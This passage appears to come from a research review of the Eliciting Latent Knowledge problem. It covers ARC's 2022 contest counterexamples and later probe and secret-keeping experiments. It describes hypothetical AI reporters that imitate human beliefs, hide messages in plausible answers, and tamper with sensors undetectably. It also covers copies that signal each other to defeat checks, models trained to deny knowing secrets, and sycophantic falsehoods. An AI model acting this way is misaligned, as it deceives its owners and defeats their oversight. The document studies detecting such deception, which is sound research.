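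Another response is to ask why a reporter is consistent, since a simulator gets consistent answers by searching for a story that fits. This idea is related to the Alignment Research Center's later work in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

### Coherence in later work

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't by itself rule out consistency checks, although these also depend only on the reporter's answers. The theorem assumes that training scores honest and cheating reporters equally, and a penalty for inconsistency across inputs is meant to break that tie. The tie returns only if a cheating reporter passes the checks as well as an honest one, and the theorem doesn't settle whether that is possible or how much computation it takes.

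For the builder, the most relevant later theory comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They study methods that make a language model more accurate without new labels, by looking for answers that fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

log₂ [P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) × …]

where each probability comes from the model's predictions, given the questions and the answers so far. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given all the current answers to the others. Over time, it tends to settle on sets of answers that predict one another well.

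Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring coherence is equivalent to penalising answers that take many bits to describe under the model's prior. Among penalties of this kind, the one using the prior closest to the process that generates the data gives the best lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The researchers argue that for language models, this means using a pretrained model as the prior. In preliminary experiments, measures of coherence tracked truthfulness better than a language model acting as judge did.

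This gives consistency a firmer theoretical basis than it had in 2021, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with the process that generates the data. If people generate the data by writing down what they believe, the most accurate policy is to predict what they believe. The theorem is also about description length, whereas ARC's dispute is about the computation needed to produce a convincing set of answers.

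In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the breaker's claim that false answers can be consistent. One method they tested trains a simple detector on a model's internal activity to give confident, opposite verdicts on contradictory statements. Another repeatedly uses the model's own answers as examples for further questions, a process that Qiu and colleagues treat in their theory as an approximate search for coherence.

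In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods worse at picking the correct solution. Another test used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Most methods identified political leaning well but accuracy badly, because they found whichever feature was more prominent in the model. Combining several detectors, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only partly.

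A political leaning can satisfy a consistency check, as truth can, because if a statement leans one way, its denial will usually lean the other. A human simulator can also pass, since a person who believes that the diamond is safe will deny that it is unsafe. ARC's correlation check is more demanding than this, so the results of Canavan and colleagues don't show that it would fail. They also don't compare how hard it is to cheat with how hard it is to translate honestly, and ARC needs its intermediate model for that comparison.

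## The 2022 prize contest and its extra pessimistic assumptions

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's side of the game. To win a prize, an entrant had to propose a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. The strategy didn't have to solve ELK. ARC offered at least $5,000 for a strategy that failed only under a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and up to $50,000 for one it hadn't considered, if it looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea.

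*Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, describes the contest as mostly a way to find researchers for ARC to hire. ARC also wanted to support people who were learning the problem, so it paid for good ideas even when it already knew them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Among the first 30 proposals, the largest prize was $20,000, awarded to Sam Marks, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but sat on ARC's board.

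### Nine features at once

Entrants had to assume a test case with nine features. Six come from the rounds already described: concepts that are very hard to translate, a human model much simpler than the predictor, translation that needs enormous amounts of computation, human inference that is comparatively easy, mistaken beliefs that become predictable before the truth does, and a huge predictor with a short description. The other three concern tampering:

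- The predictor can correctly foresee tampering when nothing looks suspicious to a person.
- Once tampering has happened, it may be that nothing anyone does afterwards will reveal it.
- Plans for undetectable tampering may have nothing in common with plans for detectable tampering that a person could recognise.

A winning strategy had to work when all nine pessimistic assumptions were true. If the assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all nine being true would be 1 in 512. They aren't independent, because a huge predictor with alien concepts would satisfy several of them at once. Even so, a strategy that fails only when all nine are true might work in most of the situations people could end up in.

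ARC also warned entrants that, whatever loss the builder writes down, the breaker will look for a case where the model gives whatever answers minimise that loss. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy works even if it does.

### More cameras, and imaginary ones

The features about tampering address a natural suggestion, helping the labellers see more. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replies to versions of this suggestion from David Dalrymple (known online as Davidad), Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. He claims only that the failures he describes are possible. He writes that estimating their probability would also be interesting, but that is "definitely not what I'm doing here". ARC later gave retroactive prizes of $5,000 to Dalrymple, $3,000 to Kumar, $2,000 to Maxwell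 and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit.

One proposal is to install extra sensors that the predictor never has to forecast, and show their readings to the people who label the data. Christiano's bad reporter predicts the readings of every sensor, including the extra ones, and then outputs what a person would conclude from them all. Working out where the extra sensors are may take little computation, and where this is uncertain, the reporter can still predict what a hypothetical sensor would read.

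A more ambitious proposal is to train a model that takes a description of a sensor and predicts what that sensor would show. People could then consult thousands of sensors that nobody built. But the training data contain only real sensors. If the model's information rules out a microphone behind the pedestal and somebody enters a description of one, it may predict as if something odd had happened to the data, rather than as if the microphone existed.

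Christiano also describes tampering that no sensor would reveal. The AI might covertly build tiny machines that take apart everything in the room and replace it with fakes. If someone broke an egg to check whether it was real, the machines would imitate the sound of the shell and quickly make a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If a model were then asked what an imaginary sensor would have shown, the tampered reading might be the correct answer.

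In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, one of the retroactive winners disputed this. The winner proposed having another AI write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor, which people could test separately, so nobody would have to describe a magical device. Sensors differ in only a limited number of ways, such as wavelength, scale and density, so people could cover most of the possibilities. A separate AI would pick the readings most likely to make people reject a plan and explain them in under five pages. The winner couldn't think of a case in which the machines would all become active before a tiny sensor somewhere detected them, and asked for a specific example.

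This is a good reply to the army of machines, which must come from somewhere and pass through earlier stages. It is less convincing against an AI that disables sensors one at a time and makes each failure look like an ordinary fault. But Christiano wrote that the builder has to show that such a plan is impossible, so under the contest's rules he didn't need an example that would satisfy the winner.

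Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that the operators could use their control of the training data to teach a model about imaginary sensors. They could record audio from a real sensor, remove the sensor from the scene the model sees, and keep the recording as the correct answer, so that a model that expected silence would do badly. Someone replying on the Alignment Research Center's side worried that the model would learn to predict whatever process the operators used to make up the data. That would be the human simulator problem again, with a person's idea of a sensor in place of a person's idea of the diamond. The respondent accepted that removing knowledge from the model would be a real change to the strategy, but doubted that a model could know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones.

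Experiments carried out *after* the AI has acted have their own difficulty, because an experiment designed by an AI can itself be a form of tampering. A builder might hope that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it. Suppose that tampering for 10N + 100 steps leaves damage that takes N steps to expose. A simple attack of 200 steps takes only 10 to expose. But an attack of 2,200 steps takes 210, and in that time an experiment could produce equally alarming evidence in a room where nothing was wrong. The most thoroughly tampered room would look the safest. (Christiano's own example, an attack of 1,100 steps that takes 100 to expose, falls just short, since by his formula even the shortest attack takes 100 steps.)

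A builder could also look for plans that start suspiciously, since a plan that shows a false picture of a diamond might start in the same way as one that shows an obviously impossible picture. In Christiano's extreme counterexample, the AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code computed in advance. If any of those actions changes, no tampering happens, so there is no version with an obviously impossible picture to compare. It is hard to see why an ordinary vault controller would do this. His other version is much easier to believe because it needs only a chaotic environment, where a small change early in the plan alters what is possible later.

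### Cheats that the judges treated as free

ARC gave at most an honorable mention to strategies that it could defeat without a substantial new assumption.

One such strategy rewards reporters whose answers vary, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. ARC's bad reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out the probability a person would assign to each explanation of the video, then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

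This reporter can easily look more informative than an honest one. Suppose that 1% of the plans behind a certain kind of video hide a theft, but a person would put the chance at 10%. The honest reporter's answers have an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of about 0.08 bits each and the random reporter's about 0.47, so a reward for variety favours the random reporter.

Other entrants proposed penalising reporters that made human behaviour easy to predict, as a simulator would. A second model could try to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, or trainers could measure how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted people well. ARC's counterexample was the scrambled simulator that it also used against the stronger specificity penalty.

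A bad reporter may need only a simpler disguise. One entrant proposed training a human simulator and penalising any reporter that used a similar amount of computation or looked at similar parts of the predictor. The entrant noted that a bad reporter could get around this by wasting some computation and looking at a few parts it didn't need. Training could plausibly find that trick, because each small step away from the known simulator would lower the penalty.

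Full scrambling seems much less likely to arise in training, but it counts as free. The nine features let the breaker assume a simulator that is smaller and faster than the translator by any margin, so the scrambled version can be a thousand times larger and still beat the translator. Whether an assumption is free depends on what ARC had already assumed, not on how likely it is.

### What the winning entries cost the breaker

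ARC grouped most of the winners into six families. Counting each team once, its list looks like this:

| What the strategy does | Winners listed | What the breaker has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | Details that people can't check can efficiently carry a signal |
| Limits which parts of the predictor the reporter uses | 6 | Beliefs take fewer parts to predict than facts, or facts have no fixed place |
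| Trains a reporter for each of a series of predictors | 3 | Predictors acquire new ways of thinking abruptly |
| Compresses the predictor's state | 2 | A reporter can cheaply approximate an ideal code based on human beliefs |
| Requires similar answers in similar situations | 1 | Similar internal states can represent very different situations |
| Uses the reporter to edit the predictor | 1 | A reporter can treat the edits as messages |

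### Reporters that help another AI

Because random answers are varied but useless, the largest group of winners suggested giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if the answers helped the second AI with some task, usually guessing the predictor's activations. Other entrants asked the second AI to forecast future observations, or to attack or defend sensors. An honest account of a robbery should help with all of these tasks.

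*ELK contest submission*, by Varma, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, builds the idea into the predictor. The model has to pass its knowledge through the reporter's answers before it can make a forecast. A human simulator would discard what the model knows about the hidden theft and make its forecasts worse, while a direct translator would keep everything that human concepts can express.

The breaker first answers that the reporter could hide a signal in its answers. If a reporter can word the same answer in 16 ways, the choice of wording can carry 4 bits, while a plain yes or no carries at most 1. The reporter can also send signals through its answers to questions that people can't check. If the true answer to such a question is "no" 99% of the time, a truthful answer conveys about 0.08 bits on average, but a reporter that ignores the truth can send a full bit. The pseudonymous entrant throwaway8238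 pointed out that the time a reporter takes to give even one yes-or-no answer could carry extra information.

ARC thought such channels were almost always available, and it gave only honorable mentions to strategies that failed because of them. The prize-winning entries closed the obvious channels by removing differences in wording, restricting the possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other.

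To get around those precautions, the reporter has to hide its message in a complete and believable story about the world. ARC's simplest example uses events on the dark side of the moon, which are unrelated to the other questions the reporter has to answer. A builder can avoid asking such irrelevant questions, but a suspected robbery leaves many relevant facts uncertain, such as when the robber arrived and what they carried. Even whether anyone tampered with the camera is uncertain, so the reporter may encode part of its message in that answer.

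ARC called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption" because it wasn't clear that a reporter could encode much information this way with a reasonable amount of computation. Assuming that a scene has open details is hardly pessimistic, since every real scene has some. It is more doubtful that the reporter could find a code that survives the consistency checks, though the training setup somewhat supports the breaker's case by rewarding the reporter and the second AI for developing a code together.

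*ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* accepts that hidden messages in readable language are the proposal's biggest flaw, then extends the proposal. ARC put its author's entry in this family.

A related strategy lets the predictor pass some of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. The predictor should get the most useful help by describing the situation honestly. But it might need the result of some calculation C that is unrelated to the vault. It could then describe a room where a computer in the corner is running C and what happens next depends on the result. The helper would do the calculation, but its picture of the room would be false. It is easy to imagine a planner cheating this way if it looks for ways to use its helper, but ARC gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find this strategy.

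### Small changes in the world

Marks won a prize for requiring the reporter to be *continuous*, meaning that its answers should change only a little when the world does. ARC illustrates the idea with a series of robberies in which the fake screen goes up in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on. The tenth screen takes about 2 milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. (A camera taking 500 frames a second would catch the ninth and could miss the tenth.)

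The direct translator reports the theft every time. The human simulator reports the first nine and then suddenly puts the diamond back in the room, although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical. To penalise this, trainers can look for pairs of cases whose internal states z₁ and z₂ in the predictor are close together, and add to the loss when

|answer(z₁) − answer(z₂)| is large.

The penalty doesn't require knowing which answer is right, so it works on the cases that nobody can label. Because some facts change suddenly, ARC suggests asking about things that should vary smoothly, such as an object's position.

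The breaker attacks the assumption that nearby states represent similar situations. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and adding "not" to one of them would barely change the list while greatly changing the situation it describes. Honest answers would then change abruptly between nearby states, and a human simulator's answers might well change more smoothly.

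A builder could train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. For example, a slightly faster ball may roll over a ridge instead of back down, so a tiny difference in momentum becomes a large difference in position a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found any definition of continuity under which the translator is reliably more continuous than the simulator.

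This is one of the easier assumptions to test. Researchers can take a trained predictor, make small changes to simulated scenes, and measure how far its internal state moves. For the penalty to work, the honest reporter has to jump less than the simulator does on the cases that trainers can generate, but perfect smoothness isn't necessary.

### Throwing away what reveals a person's beliefs

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known as "P", proposed shrinking the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A compressor produces a short summary, Z, with enough information to answer a long list of questions, S. Another model tries to reconstruct the camera's picture from Z, and the compressor loses points if the reconstruction succeeds. Without the picture, a reporter would have trouble working out what a person would believe.

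ARC's counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor. The compressor calculates the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers to S, then builds the most efficient code for those sets. The summary contains a person's mistakes and almost nothing else. It can even be shorter than an honest summary, because it leaves out every fact that would mean nothing to a person.

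The hard part is the calculation. If S contains only 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, and the most naive method goes through them all. ARC said it wasn't clear whether the cheat was computationally feasible and that the strategy "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". It could think of settings where approximations take little compute, but had to assume that the predictor was in one of them. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

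The breaker seems to have a weaker case against this strategy than against the continuity penalty. That penalty fails if the predictor has an awkward but easily described structure. To defeat this strategy, the breaker also needs a fast way to approximate the ideal code, and ARC didn't describe one. But the summary is still a poor safeguard if it is honest only in some places and the vault's search can find the others.

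### A reporter for every stage

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and (jointly) Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to train a series of reporters. The builder starts with a simple predictor, for which honest translation is probably the easiest way to answer questions, and gradually makes the predictor more complex. At each stage, the penalty applies to how much the reporter changes, not to its total size.

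Suppose, as before, that a human simulator takes 1 million bits and the final translator 10 million. A penalty on total size would favour the simulator. If the translator grows over 1,000 stages, however, each honest update takes only 10,000 bits, while switching to the simulator at any stage would take about a million, so a penalty on the size of each update would favour honesty throughout. ARC compares this to a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that is honest early in training will remain so because staying honest takes only small updates.

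The breaker needs a stage at which honest translation suddenly takes many more bits. In the Game of Life, a predictor could start by tracking moving objects and later learn to track individual cells. ARC calls these two *modes* of prediction and sees no obvious halfway point between them. Introducing the new mode gradually, for example by giving it 1% of the weight in the predictor's forecasts, wouldn't avoid the jump, because the translator would still need a complete new dictionary to read it. If that dictionary takes 5 million bits and the simulator for the new mode takes 1 million, adding the simulator is simpler.

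The resulting reporter would answer honestly about whatever the predictor works out in the old way and answer as a person would about the rest.

A predictor that uses both modes might need to translate between them internally, for example to follow an object until it reaches an interesting region and then compute that region cell by cell. The reporter could reuse this translation, so its update would again be small. ARC replied that it is easy to assume the predictor would gain more by using the same bits to improve the new mode until it replaced the old one.

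The breaker now needs the new mode to appear all at once, to be difficult to translate, and to have little connection with the old one. A network that changes by small adjustments would not easily meet all three conditions, although small adjustments can add up to a new method. Researchers could check how often this happens by examining saved copies of a network from different points in training.

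### Limiting and editing what the reporter reads

Six winners limited how much of the predictor the reporter could use. If the reporter chooses which parts to read, ARC's case of a robber who disables the camera early defeats the strategy again. If the builder chooses a fixed set of parts for each question, the breaker supposes that the predictor keeps a running list of facts, so nobody can tell in advance where in the list the diamond's location will appear. If the builder hides parts at random, hoping that some reporters can translate but not imitate, the breaker supposes that imitation needs far fewer parts, so nearly every selection that allows translation also allows imitation.

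In Abram Demski's entry, trainers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". They rerun the later steps of the prediction, ask the reporter further questions, and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together. An honest reporter should now answer that the pedestal is empty, and might answer that the alarm is ringing.

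ARC's bad reporter checks one fixed spot in the predictor. If nothing has disturbed that spot, it simulates a person as usual. If something has, it treats the disturbance as a message, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and answers as a person would under that supposition. Writing the message takes only a tiny edit, so the trainers' search for the smallest change will select it. As with the scrambled simulator, the counterexample is consistent, but it is hard to believe that training would produce it. It is more plausible than scrambling in one respect, because the trainers' procedure directly rewards answers that respond sensibly to small edits.

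### Stronger and stronger judges

Several entrants outside these families wanted to train the reporter on a series of judges, each harder to fool than the one before, hoping it would learn to tell the truth instead of imitating any of them. ARC replied that the reporter might learn to imitate a judge even harder to fool than the last one in the series, who could still miss certain kinds of tampering.

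The contest's comment thread contains a long argument about one entrant's proposal. The entrant would deliberately let a weak judge mislabel some cases, give the reporter 10 points for correcting those labels, and deduct 1,000 for any deception. The entrant asked how the reporter could learn to imitate the strongest judge without ever seeing that judge's verdicts.

ARC's side answered that, in the worst case, a breaker can stipulate that training finds this ability more easily than honest translation. The respondent often imagined drawing reporters at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first with a perfect score, and left it to the builder to show that gradient descent does better. Gradient descent is not a random draw, so this picture leaves out most of what a critic of the counterexamples wants to discuss.

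Another participant gave a more persuasive reason, which needed no unusual assumptions. A reporter that fails against a second judge, then a third, may learn to imitate the best judge the trainers could ever produce. Imitating that judge gets a perfect score at every stage, just as answering honestly does.

The entrant then suggested having a random committee of 50 experts, drawn from a pool of 100, mark each answer. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, too many to simulate one by one. But a reporter could instead imitate all 100 experts together, which would give the same training answers as honesty wherever somebody in the pool knows the truth.

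Since a random scheme might fail only very rarely, the entrant also asked whether an exponentially unlikely counterexample would still count. ARC would accept a strategy that "flips coins and fails with small probability (in every possible world)". A method that fails in one training run in a billion, whatever the world is like, therefore meets the worst-case standard, but a method that always works except in one kind of world in a billion does not, even though the risk is the same for an owner who has no idea which world they live in.

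ARC sometimes objected on practical grounds. Some entrants proposed training in simulated vaults, where trainers would know the truth about every diamond. ARC answered that nobody could build enough simulations close enough to the real world, and that honesty learned in a simulation might not carry over. Others proposed rewarding the reporter for helping a *person* make forecasts. That favours the simulator, because people forecast best from descriptions that fit their own model of the world.

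### Where the judges drew the line

ARC admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize didn't consistently reflect a proposal's value.

Some entries let a reporter choose what to read, and the counterexample to some of these had the same structure as one ARC had already published but wasn't technically the same. ARC found it ambiguous whether such a counterexample counted as new. It avoided the question in most cases because the entries contained other elements that took more work to counter.

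The rules also left out some failures that critics might consider more realistic than those on the list. One entrant noted that consistency checks depend on keeping copies of the AI from communicating, and that a capable AI could leave hints for its other copies in the environment. Even fairly simple, old algorithms, the entrant added, have exploited flaws in their test environments. ARC agreed that this was an important family of counterexamples and that it applied to every proposal in the original report. But if it were the only objection to an entry, ARC would "definitely give a $50k prize". ARC described postponing such cases as a complicated aesthetic judgement about which problems to solve first.

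throwaway8238 objected from the opposite direction to most critics. After ARC published the results, this entrant went through the winning families and argued that nearly all of them quietly assume something about how the AI works inside. A reporter can't be continuous, for example, unless it has a structure in which continuity means something. The entrant concluded that nobody can elicit latent knowledge from an arbitrary AI, but that it might be possible for an AI built with a particular technique on particular hardware, and that builders should say which AI they are defending against.

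ARC had already told entrants in its rules that better data alone probably wouldn't work, and that they would need a penalty that depends on the model's internal structure. But it still wanted that penalty to work for any structure a breaker could plausibly describe. An entrant who designed a method for one kind of network would have had little chance of a prize, even if developers were going to build that kind.

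## Experiments on trained language models

Experimenters can test a reporter only where they know the answer. They have to build cases in which honest translation and some kind of imitation give different answers, keep those cases out of the reporter's training, and check which of the two the reporter learned. A language model stands in for the predictor. The reporter may be a small classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output), a second model that describes them in English, or the model itself after it has been trained to admit its own misbehavior.

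### Probes that agree on every training question

The simplest reporter is a *linear probe*, which gives each number in the activation vector h a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

A high score from a probe counts as "true". The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false case above every true one gets 0.

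In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reproduced the tie between ARC's two reporters in a small game. A language model is given a secret bit in its system prompt and should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the truth on ally trials only, where the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, and tested it on rival trials. For comparison, Jayabahu trained a second probe on both kinds of trial.

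| Model after training with rewards | Rivals answered falsely | AUROC, ally trials only | AUROC, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, smaller steps and batches | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the top two rows, the first probe ranks rival trials almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. The models in the lower rows had learned to give every rival the same bit regardless of the truth. For these models, the same training procedure produced a probe that mostly tracks the truth.

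Part of this is arithmetic. The two labels are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so for any probe trained on allies

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

No experiment could have contradicted that equation, but the values in the table could have come out either way, and the results were mixed. In a further test on one Llama model with one prompt, two probes each classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

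These results support the premise that correct labels leave the choice between reporters to inductive bias. They also count against a builder who expects that bias always to favour honesty. However, the problem was fixed by labelling trials with rivals, and in ELK nobody can label the equivalent cases. The game also provides little evidence about how hard translation is, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may only be reading a stored copy. When the model had to infer the truth, it did not reliably deceive rivals in any of the versions Jayabahu tried.

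An earlier experiment produced better results for the builder. In 2023, Alex Mallen and others trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in marked contexts. Probes trained only on truthful contexts generalised quite well to untruthful ones, and probes trained only on easy questions generalised quite well to hard ones, at least in the middle layers. Jayabahu's reversed scores come from the final layer. In the reversed cases plotted layer by layer, the probe trained on allies reached 1.000 at some earlier layers. The two experiments are therefore compatible. They lend some support to ARC's idea of penalising reporters that depend on the predictor's later results, because a network may compute what is true before it computes its answer.

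### From easy questions to hard ones

Results on ordinary factual questions are more favorable to the builder than those from Jayabahu's game. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, with limited supervision, probes can generalize from simple statements to logical combinations of them and to question answering.

Canavan and colleagues found a more surprising case of transfer. They trained one of their probes only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. Methods trained on unlabelled commands never got above 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe, which is roughly what someone looking for rare sabotage would face. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the number probe reached only 0.67. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but ARC's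 counterexample to simplicity penalties relies on translation becoming harder as the predictor grows, and here the probe worked better on the larger model.

The same researchers compared a character's agreement, which had misled such methods on maths problems, with two more superficial distractions. Adding extra punctuation to one of the two solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and changing the solution's tense shifted it by less than 2. The character's agreement, which is the closest of the three features to what a human simulator would report, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

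*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones. Even a probe trained directly on one of the harder tasks, which involves counting within a list of cities, reached only about 0.8. The poor performance appeared with lists of just three cities and got little worse with four or five. This may be because the model stores a fact about each city without ever working out the count. An honest reporter would then have to do the counting itself, as critics of ARC's limit on the computation used for translation had argued. The result shows a failure to find knowledge, but it isn't evidence of imitation.

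The most worrying results concern *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Each scored above 0.95 on data like its training data, and probes for any of five types of truth worked on the other four. But neither these probes nor earlier ones detected sycophantic falsehoods or what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, well below chance.

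A probe trained on all these kinds of data at once did well on all of them, so some direction in the network tracks truth across all of them, but training on easy cases didn't find it. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and ordinary truth in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models. This suggests that training a model to please people can itself make an ordinary truth probe fail on sycophantic answers. That failure is a problem for the builder because sycophancy is the closest thing today's models have to the human simulator's behaviour.

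*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false views. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data. One, trained on standalone statements about cities and Spanish translations, can perform poorly once the same model is holding a conversation.

### Doing without human labels

If human labels reward a reporter for copying human mistakes, a builder can try to use no labels at all. Collin Burns and others introduced the best-known method in 2022. This is the detector trained on contradictory statements that Canavan and colleagues later tested. With "yes" appended to one copy of a question and "no" to the other, it gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this loss small:

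(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It could easily have failed, since the loss doesn't measure whether answers are true.

The confident opinions of a mistaken person also bring the loss to zero. Burns recognised this and argued that it might not matter much, because a model has reason to track what is true and what people would say, but little reason to track what Bill Gates in particular would say about every question. If only a few features behave like truth, one could list them all and use known facts to choose between them. Three yes-or-no facts would be enough to choose among eight candidates.

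Choosing among the candidate features is harder than their small number suggests, because only questions that people get wrong can separate "true" from "people think it's true". Burns hoped to make the choice using further properties of truth that need no labels. The argument also depends on there being few candidates. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and others showed that the method readily finds other prominent features, including the opinion of a character in the prompt. Their result is evidence against trusting the first feature the method finds, but it does not rule out Burns's plan to find all the candidates and choose among them.

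*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports better results with a later method. A model labels its own training examples, choosing labels that are consistent and predict one another well, and is then trained on them. The researchers used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to check maths solutions, judge truthfulness and rate helpfulness. Training on the model's own labels did as well as training on the correct ones and better than training on labels from crowd workers. On tasks where the models are far better than people, it also did better than training on human labels.

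Weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and others published in 2023, directly tested the premise that people's predictable mistakes push training towards the simulator. It trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than the weaker ones, whereas a model that fitted its labels perfectly would have reproduced every predictable error. This suggests that real training leaves some of the margin for mistakes that ARC hoped for.

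Canavan and colleagues, however, cite studies in which training on faulty human labels made models less accurate, and in which human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. They also tested questions with no right answer by mixing statements of political values with maths problems. Every method without labels for the hard task was about as confident about the politics as about the maths. An owner who relied on such a reporter would get little warning that it could not answer a question.

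### Models trained to keep a secret

A different kind of experiment gives the model something to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- Another version of the same model tailors its advice to a man or a woman and denies knowing the user's gender.
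- A version of Llama 3.3 70B obeys an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as an order to reply in Polish, without revealing it.

A smaller model then acted as auditor. It was given the type of secret and had to guess the secret itself. The most effective method was to begin the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and let the model continue. This method, or a similar one in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction, but much less often for the secret word. Tools that look inside the network also helped the auditor, though less, partly because a model can refuse a question without computing the answer.

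*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much closer to ARC's reporter. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. The researchers trained it on about a million easy examples, whose answers followed from text they already had. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words before or after a passage. The researchers then applied the oracle to the secret-keepers, whose secrets appear nowhere in readable form.

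The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the network. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. A reporter that had only learned to say what a reader of the text would conclude should have done badly here, so the result supports the builder's hope that training on checkable questions teaches a reporter to read the network. But the oracle still failed to name the secret word 79% of the time, and a reporter with that error rate would give an owner little assurance of safety.

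More training of this kind can backfire. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, worked with copies of Qwen3-8B that were hiding one of five words. One would expect an oracle trained on a secret-keeper's activations to become an expert on that secret. For the models that hid a word but cooperated by giving hints, the opposite happened:

| What the oracle trained on | Names the secret word | Names it or something close |
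|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A simple probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so the reporter had the information but had learned not to report it. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse outright. Plausibly, the oracle learned to treat the word as background because it was present in every training example and never helped to answer a question. If someone had been tampering with the vault's camera throughout training, a reporter might learn to ignore the tampering in the same way. This is a simpler way for a reporter to end up giving dishonest-looking answers than the one ARC's breakers mostly worried about, in which the reporter models people.

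All these secrets are artificial, which can make them too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their families of models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secret then affected the secret-word models' activations so strongly that tools for looking inside the network seemed far more effective than they were. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary chat. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) still recovers the word from most such models by comparing their activations with those of the original model. Nobody can make this comparison for a model that learned its secrets gradually during its main training.

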